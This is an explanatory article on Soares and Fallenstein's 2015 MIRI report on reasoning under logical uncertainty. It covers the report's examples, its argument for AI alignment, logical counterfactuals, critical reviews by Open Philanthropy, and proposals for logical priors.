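# Soares and Fallenstein's "Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" (2015)

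## What is logical uncertainty, and what did the 2015 paper set out to do?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person may understand every line of a computer program and still not know what it will print. That person has the necessary facts but lacks the time or computing power to work out their consequences. In January 2015 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published a technical report on the subject, *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*. It was one of six papers in which MIRI explained what it thought researchers should understand before anyone builds an AI system smarter than people.

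### The box with two chutes

The paper opens with the example of a black box that has one input chute and two output chutes. Inside the box, a Rube Goldberg machine, which is a needlessly complex contraption, takes a ball from the input and drops it into one of the outputs. The question is which chute the ball will come out of.

Someone who has never seen inside the box cannot say where the ball will come out, because they do not know which machine it holds. This is environmental uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which world or machine one is facing. Someone who has the full blueprint and understands how each lever works may still be unable to say, because they do not have time to follow the ball past ten thousand levers. Their uncertainty is logical. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), the overview that the six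 papers support, uses the same box to make the same distinction.

A person without a blueprint can reduce their uncertainty by opening the box. A person who already has the blueprint would learn nothing from that, and needs to think for longer or buy a faster computer. Dropping a ball in would show both of them the answer, but that doesn't help when the goal is to know the result before trying, as it would be for an AI system considering a change to its own code. Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. A poker player doesn't know which cards the opponent holds, which is environmental uncertainty. The player may also not have worked out which hands those cards could make, despite knowing all the rules, which is logical uncertainty.

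### Why standard probability theory has no room for it

Probability theory works well for the person without the blueprint, who can list the machines that might be in the box, give each a probability, and add up the probabilities of those that send the ball to the top chute. But it allows the person with the blueprint only one answer. To see why, let M be a complete description of the machine and T the claim that the ball leaves by the top chute, and suppose that the machine does send it there, so that M logically implies T.

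1. "M and not T" is a contradiction, so its probability is 0.
2. P(M) = P(M and T) + P(M and not T), so P(M) = P(M and T).
3. P(T given M) = P(M and T) / P(M) = 1, provided that P(M) is above 0.

These steps don't depend on how hard it is to get from M to T, so the answer is 1 whether the machine has one lever or a billion. Someone who knows how the machine is built and still answers "fifty-fifty" is breaking the rules of the theory.

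This assumption, that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its hypotheses, is called logical omniscience. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which takes its definition of logical uncertainty from Soares and Fallenstein's paper, states the assumption as "A Bayesian knows the consequences of all of its beliefs", using "Bayesian" for a reasoner who follows the standard theory.

Omniscience is a harmless idealisation for many purposes, but here it removes the thing under study. A person who has the blueprint but cannot finish the calculation still has to bet, plan, or decide whether to stand under the top chute, and some estimates are surely more sensible than others. The theory cannot rank these estimates because, under it, every estimate except the right answer is an error.

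The reasoner could also ignore the blueprint and treat the machine as a coin toss, which gives a probability of one half. But that discards whatever they have worked out so far. If they have traced the ball through half of the levers and found it drifting steadily towards the top, their estimate should change, but the theory has no rule for how much.

Logical uncertainty affects ordinary learning from experience as well as mathematics. Suppose the box is equally likely to hold machine A or machine B, and a ball comes out at the top. If A sends balls to the top and B sends them to the bottom, the box certainly holds A. If both send balls to the top, the odds stay even. A reasoner who has both blueprints but cannot work out where either machine sends the ball does not know which update to make. *Embedded Agency* states the same conclusion more bluntly: "we don't know how ordinary empirical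 reasoning works".

### A program that hunts for a proof

Readers discussing the paper online raised a cleaner example than a physical machine, which might have a lever that sticks. In their example, a program searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that uses fewer than a googol (10^100) symbols. It goes through every string below that length, runs a proof checker on each one, and stops if one passes. At the end it prints either "proof found" or "no proof found".

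The zeta function is a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that this function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points whose real part is exactly one half. In 2015 nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true.

The search program is only a few lines long, and a competent programmer in 2015 could have understood all of it, but nobody could tell which of its two outputs was logically impossible. It would output "No proof found" if the hypothesis were false, if it were true but unprovable from the axioms, or if every proof of it were longer than a googol symbols.

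To make the example exact, the program needs a fixed standard for what counts as a proof and a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument, can supply the standard. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on a project that added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. With that standard and statement, one could write out the whole program exactly and still not know what it would print.

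On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

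The proof is also far shorter than a googol symbols. The full proof, exported in raw form for the checkers, takes up 61,570,595,788 bytes (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), which is at most about 6.2 × 10^10 symbols. So if the program searches in Lean's system, it prints "proof found".

Deduction alone removed the uncertainty, without anyone running the program or discovering a new fact about it. Running it would not have helped, because even with an alphabet of two symbols there are more strings of length 300 than atoms in the observable universe. Sutherland's audit found that Alpöge's proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the answer had followed from those axioms all along.

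The checkers used deduction, although most people learned the result by reading their verdicts, which is a kind of observation. A logically omniscient reasoner would have needed neither the checkers nor Alpöge. Under the standard theory, the correct probability for "proof found" in 2015 was already 1, so a mathematician who then thought it likely but wasn't sure was making a mistake. This seems a harsh judgment of a sensible person, and a theory of logical uncertainty would have to explain what that person was getting right.

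Much about the program is still uncertain, including which proof it would find first and how long that proof is, even though the answers follow from the same few lines of code.

### From chutes to sentences of arithmetic

To treat this mathematically, Soares and Fallenstein needed something precise for the reasoner to be uncertain about, and they followed the existing literature in choosing sentences of logic. A logical sentence is a statement in a formal language with an exact grammar that is either true or false, such as "there is no largest prime number". A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or derived from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it.

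The usual choice of axioms is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set for the whole numbers. It covers adding one, addition, multiplication, and the principle of induction, by which anything true of zero, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, is true of every number. PA is strong enough to state what any given program does, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that one can write a sentence in its language that is true if and only if the machine drops the ball into the top chute.

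For example, suppose the ball in a toy machine starts at position 1 and moves from any position s to the remainder when s² + 1 is divided by 1,000,003. Its path begins 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, 458,330. After a billion moves, it falls into the top chute if its position is even and the bottom chute if its position is odd. This describes the machine completely, but few readers could say which chute the ball falls into.

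The path of the ball is a list of numbers, and a single number can stand for a whole list. The list 3, 1, 4, for instance, becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5⁴ = 15,000, and factoring 15,000 into primes gives the list back. The claim about the chute then turns into a claim about whole numbers:

> There is a number h that encodes a list of positions that starts with 1, where each later position follows from the one before by the rule and the position after a billion moves is even.

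Remainders, primes and factoring can all be defined using addition and multiplication, so PA can express them. Uncertainty about the ball is therefore uncertainty about a sentence of arithmetic.

The toy also shows how someone can make partial progress. The ball has only 1,000,003 possible positions, so it must repeat one within that many moves and then keep going round the same loop. A patient reader can find the loop and skip most of the billion moves. Noticing this brings the reader much closer to the answer without any information about the box beyond what was already in the blueprint.

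With both the box and the search program, the reasoner is uncertain because it has not found a proof that exists, not because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that PA, if it is consistent, can neither prove nor disprove some sentences of its own language. The sentence about the ball is not one of these, because the machine stops after finitely many steps, and writing out the full record of those steps gives a proof. PA also settles what the search program prints, because the program has a finite list of strings to try. This is true even though in 2015 nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis itself was undecidable.

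A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles every sentence of its language as true or false. PA is incomplete, but one can extend it to a complete theory by adding either a sentence it leaves open or that sentence's negation, then repeating this without end for the sentences still open. Both choices are consistent at every step, so infinitely many complete theories contain PA. No program can list all the sentences of even one of them. Logicians before 2015 had given complete theories the role that possible worlds play in ordinary probability theory, and the paper starts from that choice.

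### What the paper was for

MIRI released the paper on 9 January 2015 and described it in the announcement, *New report*, as the third of six major reports on the institute's research agenda. Soares and Fallenstein also wrote the overview of that agenda, first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI announced the overview's present title in July 2016 to distinguish it from a newer agenda on machine learning.

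The overview divides making advanced AI safe into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, specifying goals that are beneficial, and making sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. Logical uncertainty is part of the first challenge, along with decision theory, how an agent should model a world that contains it, and how an agent can reason about agents smarter than itself. The two remaining papers deal with correction and with learning human values.

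"Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty" had modest aims. Soares and Fallenstein say that it mostly motivates the subject and summarises the state of the field, and that it contains one very minor new technical result. They refer readers who want more mathematics to Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* (mid-2014). They write in the abstract that "no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty yet exists", and the paper does not offer one.

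Soares and Fallenstein traced the study of probabilities for logical sentences back to Jerzy Łoś in 1955 and Haim Gaifman in 1964. They credited Joseph Halpern, Marcus Hutter, Abram Demski and Christiano, among many others, with continuing it.

A reasoner that gives some probability to the machine doing what it does not in fact do must consider a possibility that logic rules out. In Section 2, Soares and Fallenstein ask what such an "impossible possibility" is, and in Section 3 they ask how probable each one should be before the reasoner has proved anything. Both sections deal only with sentences of logic, a restriction adopted for convenience. In the overview, they call it "a useful starting point" and admit that it is unclear how well it captures the reasoning of a realistic agent. They argue in Section 4 that the theory will eventually have to move beyond such sentences, and in Section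 5 they return to the design of AI systems that are reliably aligned with human interests.

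## Why did the authors hold that aligned AI needs a theory of it?

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of logical uncertainty because they expected AI systems smarter than people to rely on this kind of reasoning when mistakes would cost the most. In the abstract that MIRI published, they say that researchers need a better theory to develop the tools for building "highly reliable artificial reasoners". The full argument is spread over the paper's introduction and the overview of the agenda. In steps, it comes to this:

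1. Nearly all practical reasoning involves logical uncertainty.
2. A smarter-than-human system will also reason this way, whenever it weighs a plan, writes software or predicts another agent.
3. If the system becomes that smart by rewriting itself, the result depends on how well it predicted a program that it knew but had not yet run.
4. People cannot justify confidence in such a system unless they know what it means to reason well under logical uncertainty.
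5. Nobody yet knows this.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Soares and Fallenstein point out that no one can deduce all the consequences of a plan, a piece of software or an observation. A faster computer can deduce more of them, but still not all. A system that reasons about the world it belongs to can never finish, because a complete simulation of that world would have to include the computer running the simulation, and so on without end.

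Critics have mostly attacked the claim that confidence requires theory. Soares and Fallenstein support it with an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, which develops designs by variation and selection, was used to design an oscillator. It turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The output oscillated, so the design passed its test, but it presumably would have failed without those computers nearby.

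Soares and Fallenstein conclude that testing and intuition are not enough when the stakes are very high. They want people to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that system solves it. People cannot explain why a system works until it exists, but they can start studying the problem before then. For logical uncertainty, that means saying what makes an estimate good when the reasoner cannot finish the calculation.

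### Poe, Shannon and the order of work

The overview illustrates this with chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe compared the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, so gears can carry it out. In chess no move follows necessarily from the position, so Poe concluded that no mere machine could play.

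Soares and Fallenstein wanted a foundation for general reasoning like the one Claude Shannon gave computer chess in 1950. Shannon described an ideal player that lays out every possible continuation as a tree, marks each final position as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards to find the best move. The tree is far too large for anyone to run this procedure, but programmers can use it to understand what a practical chess program is approximating when it looks a few moves ahead and guesses the rest.

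The analogy shows that an ideal nobody can run may still be useful, but not that the ideal has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application came before theory. Soares also concedes this in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, but calls that order imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent. Their case therefore depends on how much harm errors could do, because engineers who build something before they understand it need to survive their early failures and be able to correct them.

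Soares and Fallenstein thought some tasks could safely be left to an early AI system, but not developing a theory of logical uncertainty. Someone who understands probability theory can ask a machine for better approximations to it. Without that understanding, they would struggle even to explain what "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" means, and so could hardly check the machine's answer.

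### Predicting a smarter successor

A system that improves itself has to judge its next version before switching to it. Program verification, which uses proof to show that software meets a specification, can handle some such cases. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that it could ensure that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement. It would be less suited to an artificial general running a whole war, because the general could invent strategies that nobody had listed.

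The parent system cannot compute what its successor will do. If it could work out the successor's choice in every situation, it could make those choices itself, and the successor would be no smarter than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The principle rules out backwards induction, the usual method for planning around other agents, because that method requires the planner to work out each later agent's move and reason back from it.

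The parent can still reach general conclusions about its successor. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. People could not predict its moves, but they studied how it searched the tree of possible games and had good reason to believe it was trying to win. A parent system needs similarly well-founded beliefs about its successor's aims and reliability.

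Löb's theorem prevents a parent that reasons by formal proof from arguing that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. By the theorem, if a consistent system at least as strong as PA proves "if I can prove S, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that endorsed all its own proofs in advance would accept that conditional even when S is "0 = 1", and so would prove that 0 = 1. The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but a long line of successors would then lose strength at every step.

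In the abstract of their companion report, Fallenstein and Soares conceded that real agents are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they studied proof because it was the best available model of abstract reasoning. The overview adds that many of the same obstacles carry over to early systems of probabilistic logic.

Proof may still play a larger role in practice than that concession suggests. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that each modification a program makes to itself should come with a proof that the program keeps certain properties. She cites progress in verification and large language models as a reason to revisit the idea. Where this works, the system doesn't need to estimate whether those properties will hold. But someone must first write them down, which is far easier for "never overwrites this file" than for "keeps serving human interests".

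### Supposing that a program does what it does not do

A system choosing between actions has to predict what would happen if it took each one. If the system is a deterministic program, it will take exactly one of them, and the supposition that it takes any other is logically false.

Soares gives the example of a tiny program containing an agent whose goal is the outcome High. The agent can output One, Two or Three. Its internal table lists Two as the way to get High, so it outputs Two. The table is wrong, because Two actually leads to Medium and Three leads to High. A reader easily sees that Three was the best action. But the agent's code always returns Two, so supposing that it returns Three contradicts the program. The reader gets around this by imagining the program with the agent replaced by "Three".

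That method fails when the agent's code appears in more than one place. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use the prisoner's dilemma, played once by two identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Under causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, an agent compares its possible actions while holding fixed everything they do not cause. The agent's choice has no physical effect on the copy, so the copy's probability of cooperating stays at some number p. The expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, for defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so the agent and its copy both defect and each gets 1.

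But the payoffs of 3 and 0 are impossible here, because identical deterministic programs cannot do different things. The agent gets 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want the agent to consider what would happen if its *algorithm* output "cooperate", which would change the copy's action as well as its own. They call this a logical counterfactual. Many decision theorists still think defection is rational, since the agent does better by defecting whatever the copy does. Soares and Fallenstein accept that this is the right advice for someone who can reprogram one agent after the copying, but they think it is wrong for someone writing the algorithm that both will run.

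The rule "change every copy" can be applied only once it is clear what counts as a copy. In the overview, Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language. The two programs' outputs must agree, even though they may not share a line of code. Comparing the code would miss this connection, and no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same output.

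They also ask about an opponent that matches the agent's action only 98% of the time. If that rate holds whichever action the agent takes, cooperating yields an expected 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 and defecting yields 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04, so the agent should cooperate. Two unrelated programs that each cooperate in 99% of games, independently of each other, also match about 98% of the time, since 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. If the agent is one of these programs, its choice is no evidence of what the other will do, and defecting yields 2.98 against 1.98 for cooperating. The right choice depends on why the programs match, which can't be inferred from the match rate.

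A theory of logical uncertainty would help with this by giving probabilities to joint claims such as "I defect and the other program defects", which would distinguish the two pairs. But it would not provide a general way to determine what follows from a false supposition.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cooperate. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So "if I cooperate, I get nothing" and "if I cooperate, I get a million" both have a probability of at least 99%, and the agent can't use them to choose.

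Conditional probability does better, because it is calculated only over the cases where the agent cooperates. But it gives what to believe after learning that the agent cooperated, which may differ from what cooperating would cause. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes the better action, it has probably been damaged and would need an expensive reset, so the better action can look worse. Once the agent has proved which action it will take, the other actions have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined.

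*Embedded Agency* reports that an agent that learns about its options by occasionally acting at random still gets wrong answers in some cases. The right answers look obvious to people because they stand outside the problem and have defined it as a function of the agent. The agent cannot observe that function from inside the problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) is more optimistic and calls the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". In support of that view, mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, but nobody has written down the rule by which they decide which consequences to follow and which to leave alone.

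Soares and Fallenstein worried that a very capable agent could still make such suppositions badly. In one of their cases, a researcher who can predict the agent perfectly has a computer virus that would cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. The researcher will release it only if sure that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. An agent following causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher doesn't release the virus.

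The first agent would not fully repair itself either. It would rewrite its code to cooperate before anyone copied it, since that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. But it would see no reason to guard against someone who already had its old code, because nothing it does now can *cause* that code to change.

### What the reviewers doubted

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five of MIRI's recent papers and results, four of them on logical uncertainty. Four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers took part, and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. The January 2015 paper was not among the five, so the reviews are relevant to its argument more than to its text.

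Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had limited potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research, though it called the second judgement "particularly tentative". The advisers compared the total output with one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

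The individual comments appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One adviser expected future agents to reason by heuristics and use logic when it was useful, and doubted that problems in the foundations of logic would matter to them. Another expected people to train systems to reason well and then test their reliability by experiment. An adviser reviewing a paper on probabilities for logical sentences objected that its results guaranteed good behaviour only after enough time to think, so a system could meet that standard and still be certain of something false when it had to act. The adviser added that a system that missed many patterns could be safe if it was suitably unsure.

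One adviser was "not very convinced" by the self-modification argument as a reason to study logical uncertainty, but accepted that better-understood methods are likely to be safer. Another thought there were easier ways around the obstacle from Löb's theorem, such as giving the first system enough extra axioms to approve any chosen finite number of successors.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) agreed with much of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because mathematics had no better tool for handling claims like "this program outputs 7". He thought a finite supply of axioms helped "in a sense" but did not address the underlying problem. He also replied that heuristics probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work.

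That answer depends on the assumption that a trained system approximates some ideal that people could write down and study, which the advisers doubted. Soares thought the disagreement was instead about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI arrives first. The reviewed theorems could not settle either question.

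He also disputed a reviewer's claim that a theory of counterfactuals would help with logical uncertainty but not the other way round. He replied that an agent facing its copy needs probabilities for both "my function outputs cooperate" and "my function outputs defect", though at least one is impossible. This is a good argument that logical uncertainty is part of the problem, but the cosmic-ray example shows that those probabilities would not be enough.

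A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it attributed the change largely to a respected machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's 2016 work on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its technical advisers' views.

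### Does the theory have to come first?

MIRI's supporters have defended this kind of research for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, sort the defences into four. The most modest is that the work has some value for safety, whatever else people study. The second, "deconfusion", is stronger: nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about what reasoning and agency are. The third, "precise specification", is that alignment needs a theory exact enough to build at least one trustworthy system from the ground up. The fourth, "prediction", is that it needs a theory that can roughly forecast how any agent will behave, however people built it.

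The chess analogy fits precise specification best, since a programmer can build from Shannon's tree. By 2017 Soares was defending the work as a general aid against many kinds of failure, which is closer to deconfusion. That aim is easier to justify, but success is harder to define.

Rice and Manheim also collect the objections. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that theories of rationality will stay too imprecise to support the layers of engineering that people would have to build on them. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Dewey observed that the closest existing theories don't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. One such theory is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning from data that no computer can run. Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Soares and Fallenstein built on, worried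 that such research might speed up AI development.

Developers did not need a theory of logical uncertainty to build today's large neural networks, which can reason well enough to write software and prove theorems. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in the overview that people might build generally intelligent systems before understanding reliable reasoning well enough to align them, and they called that situation risky. The success of deep learning supports the advisers' doubts about whether MIRI's formal work would apply, but it doesn't show that people can safely do without a theory.

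One could test part of the claim by giving a model the code of many programs, asking for the probability that each prints 1, and then running them to see whether about 70% of the claims it rated at 70% are true. Good results would show that training can produce sound estimates without a theory of what makes them sound. But the test only covers programs short enough to run. One of the advisers in 2016 found the same problem in a MIRI theorem, which in effect assumed that a predictor that does well on short computations will also do well on long ones. A system judging a smarter successor would have to rely on that assumption too, because it needs its answer before the successor runs.

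## What is a logically impossible possibility, and how likely should each one be?

Mathematicians have long entertained the "impossible possibilities" that Soares and Fallenstein ask about. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) repeats Haim Gaifman's example of Marin Mersenne, who believed in the seventeenth century that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Nobody published its factors until 1903. Together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication, this belief implies that 0 = 1, but he never drew that conclusion because he had not found the factors. As far as he knew, the number could be prime, although logic rules it out.

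A reader of the post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong suggested the more exact term "logically impossible epistemic possibility". It means something that logic rules out but that is possible as far as the reasoner knows.

### Probabilities over complete theories

The usual starting point is a coherent distribution, which extends the idea of consistency from sets of sentences to probabilities. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define it for a theory T, such as PA. A function P that gives every sentence a number from 0 to 1 is coherent with respect to T if it obeys two rules:

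1. If T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
2. If T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

Other familiar laws follow. A sentence and its negation cannot both be true, and T proves that one of them is, so their probabilities add to 1. If T proves "φ implies ψ", then φ and "not ψ" exclude each other, so P(φ) + P(not ψ) is at most 1, which means P(φ) is at most P(ψ).

Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent distribution P is equivalent to a probability distribution over complete theories that contain T, where P(φ) is the chance that a complete theory drawn at random contains φ. Any P defined this way obeys both rules, because every theory that can be drawn contains all of T's theorems and none contains two sentences that exclude each other. Conversely, a coherent P can be used to draw a complete theory by going through all the sentences in order and adding each sentence or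 its negation, with the probability P gives it conditional on the choices already made. The choices made at any point are consistent with T, since P gives probability 0 to any combination that T refutes, so the result is a complete theory containing T.

This doesn't help the person with the blueprint, because a coherent distribution over PA describes what a reasoner would believe after thinking forever. PA proves what every halting program prints, so if a program prints 7, the first rule gives "it prints 7" probability 1, and "it prints 8" gets probability 0. Only sentences that PA neither proves nor disproves can have probabilities between 0 and 1.

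A limited reasoner's uncertainty must therefore lie in its approximations to a coherent distribution. In their overview, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that such a reasoner can treat any assignment of truth values that "looks consistent so far" as possible, if it discards the assignment as soon as it finds a contradiction.

### A worked example with three sentences

Suppose that the reasoner at first treats the sentences A, B and "A implies B" as unrelated. There are eight ways to call them true or false, and it gives each a probability of 1/8.

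| A | B | "A implies B" | When the reasoner discards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | never |
| true | true | false | on checking consistency |
| true | false | true | on checking consistency |
| true | false | false | on proving "A implies B" |
| false | true | true | on proving A |
| false | true | false | on checking consistency |
| false | false | true | on proving A |
| false | false | false | on checking consistency |

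B is true in four of the eight assignments, so its probability starts at 1/2. Once the reasoner notices what "implies" means, it discards four assignments. B is true in two of the remaining four, so its probability is still 1/2. A proof of "A implies B" removes one more assignment and raises B's probability to 2/3. A proof of A then leaves only the first row, so B's probability becomes 1. The reasoner could initially give 1/8 to the third row, in which A and "A implies B" are true but B is false, only because it hadn't yet noticed the contradiction.

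The probability of A also drops, from 1/2 to 1/3, when the reasoner proves "A implies B", because A can now be true only if B is. Suppose the reasoner then proves that A implies C, D, E and so on, all unrelated sentences with probability 1/2. After n such proofs, counting the one for B, A has probability 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is below one in a thousand once n is ten. A may still be true, so a person who chose which theorems to show the reasoner could make a true sentence's probability as low as they liked. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a later prior that prevents this by giving every undecided sentence a minimum probability that holds whatever order the proofs come in.

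Discarding contradictions is also a weak constraint. A reasoner could give 100% to both "the program prints 0" and "the program prints 1" until it had run the program, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. The 2/3 for B came from the eight equal weights, which nobody had justified. A reasoner needs a better way to choose its starting weights.

### What people wanted from a logical prior

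A logical prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner gives to logical sentences before proving or refuting them. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors asked what prior a reasoner should have if it has one particular model of Peano arithmetic (PA) in mind, meaning one structure that satisfies the axioms, but cannot compute which one.

Soares and Fallenstein's paper lists eight desirable properties, according to Eisenstat (2015), in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*. The wider literature contains more. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collected seventeen properties that people had asked of good reasoning under logical uncertainty. Besides coherence, these are the ones that matter most for choosing a prior:

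- Computable approximability: a program that keeps running can get ever closer to the prior. I. J. Good had this idea by 1950.
- Non-dogmatism: no sentence gets probability 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof. Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0 or 1, so a reasoner that starts there is stuck.
- Uniform non-dogmatism: any consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets a positive probability as a whole. This is harder than it sounds for PA, which has infinitely many axioms. If a reasoner gave each of infinitely many axioms 99%, independently of the others, it would give all of them together 0.
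- Gaifman inductivity: as the reasoner sees more and more instances of a true claim about all numbers, its confidence in the claim approaches 1.
- Learning of statistical patterns: when nothing more specific is known, a sentence gets a probability that matches how often similar sentences are true.

Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* reports on a December 2013 MIRI workshop whose participants also wanted fast approximate updating on new axioms. They asked that any sentence of length ℓ get a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ), unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.

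### Demski's random theories

Demski's prior comes from building a theory at random, one sentence at a time. In Hahn's version of the process, it goes as follows:

1. Start with no sentences, or with a set of axioms such as PA.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with a chance proportional to 2^(−length), so that short sentences come up more often.
3. Add the sentence if it is consistent with everything chosen so far. Otherwise discard it.
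4. Go back to step 2, without end.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the theory. The process eventually settles every sentence. A provable sentence can never contradict the others, so the process will draw and keep it, and its probability is 1. The other rules of coherence hold for similar reasons.

The floor on a sentence's probability comes from its chance of being drawn first. If sentences are written in a binary code whose weights add up to at most 1, a 20-bit sentence has a chance of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million, of being drawn first. If it is drawn first and is consistent with the starting axioms, the process keeps it, so its probability is at least that high.

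No program can carry out step 3 exactly, because no general procedure detects every consistent set of sentences. Demski's approximation runs many times, searching for contradictions for a limited time t in each run. When the program finds one, it removes the latest sentence and continues. To estimate the probability of A, it stops each run when A or "not A" appears, adds one to the matching tally, and raises t for the next run. The share of runs that end in A approaches the true value because any contradiction can be found in finite time, so runs with undetected contradictions become rare as t grows.

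Logical uncertainty arises in these approximations. If the proof of a sentence is too long to find in time t, the program treats the sentence like any other unproved one and evaluates it by how well it fits what the program has found. Demski expected the probability of a general claim to tend to rise as more of its instances were confirmed, but said that making this precise would need further assumptions.

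He later worked with Fallenstein and a third researcher on a version that draws random programs instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a process that treats everything a program prints as a list of sentences and adds the whole list if it is consistent with the theory so far. One short program can print all the axioms of PA, so the process has a positive chance of adding all of PA in a single draw.

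### Learning a general law from its instances

Demski conceded that his prior lacks Gaifman inductivity, meaning that a reasoner using it could confirm every instance of a general claim and still not approach certainty in the claim. For example, suppose the process starts from PA, and ψ(n) is the sentence "the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". If PA is consistent, it proves ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, since each takes only a finite check. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)". The negation of that claim is therefore consistent with PA, and Demski's prior gives the negation a probability of at least 2^(−length), however many instances the reasoner confirms.

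Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, wanted a prior that could learn such laws. The Gaifman condition, in its simplest form, requires that

> P(for every n, ψ(n)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)) as n grows.

After the first n instances are confirmed, the general law has probability P(law) / P(first n instances). Suppose the law starts at 0.01. If the probability of the instances also falls towards 0.01 as n grows, as the condition requires, confidence in the law rises towards 1. If that probability levels off at 0.04 instead, confidence never exceeds 0.25. The law must also start with a probability above 0, because otherwise no number of instances can raise it.

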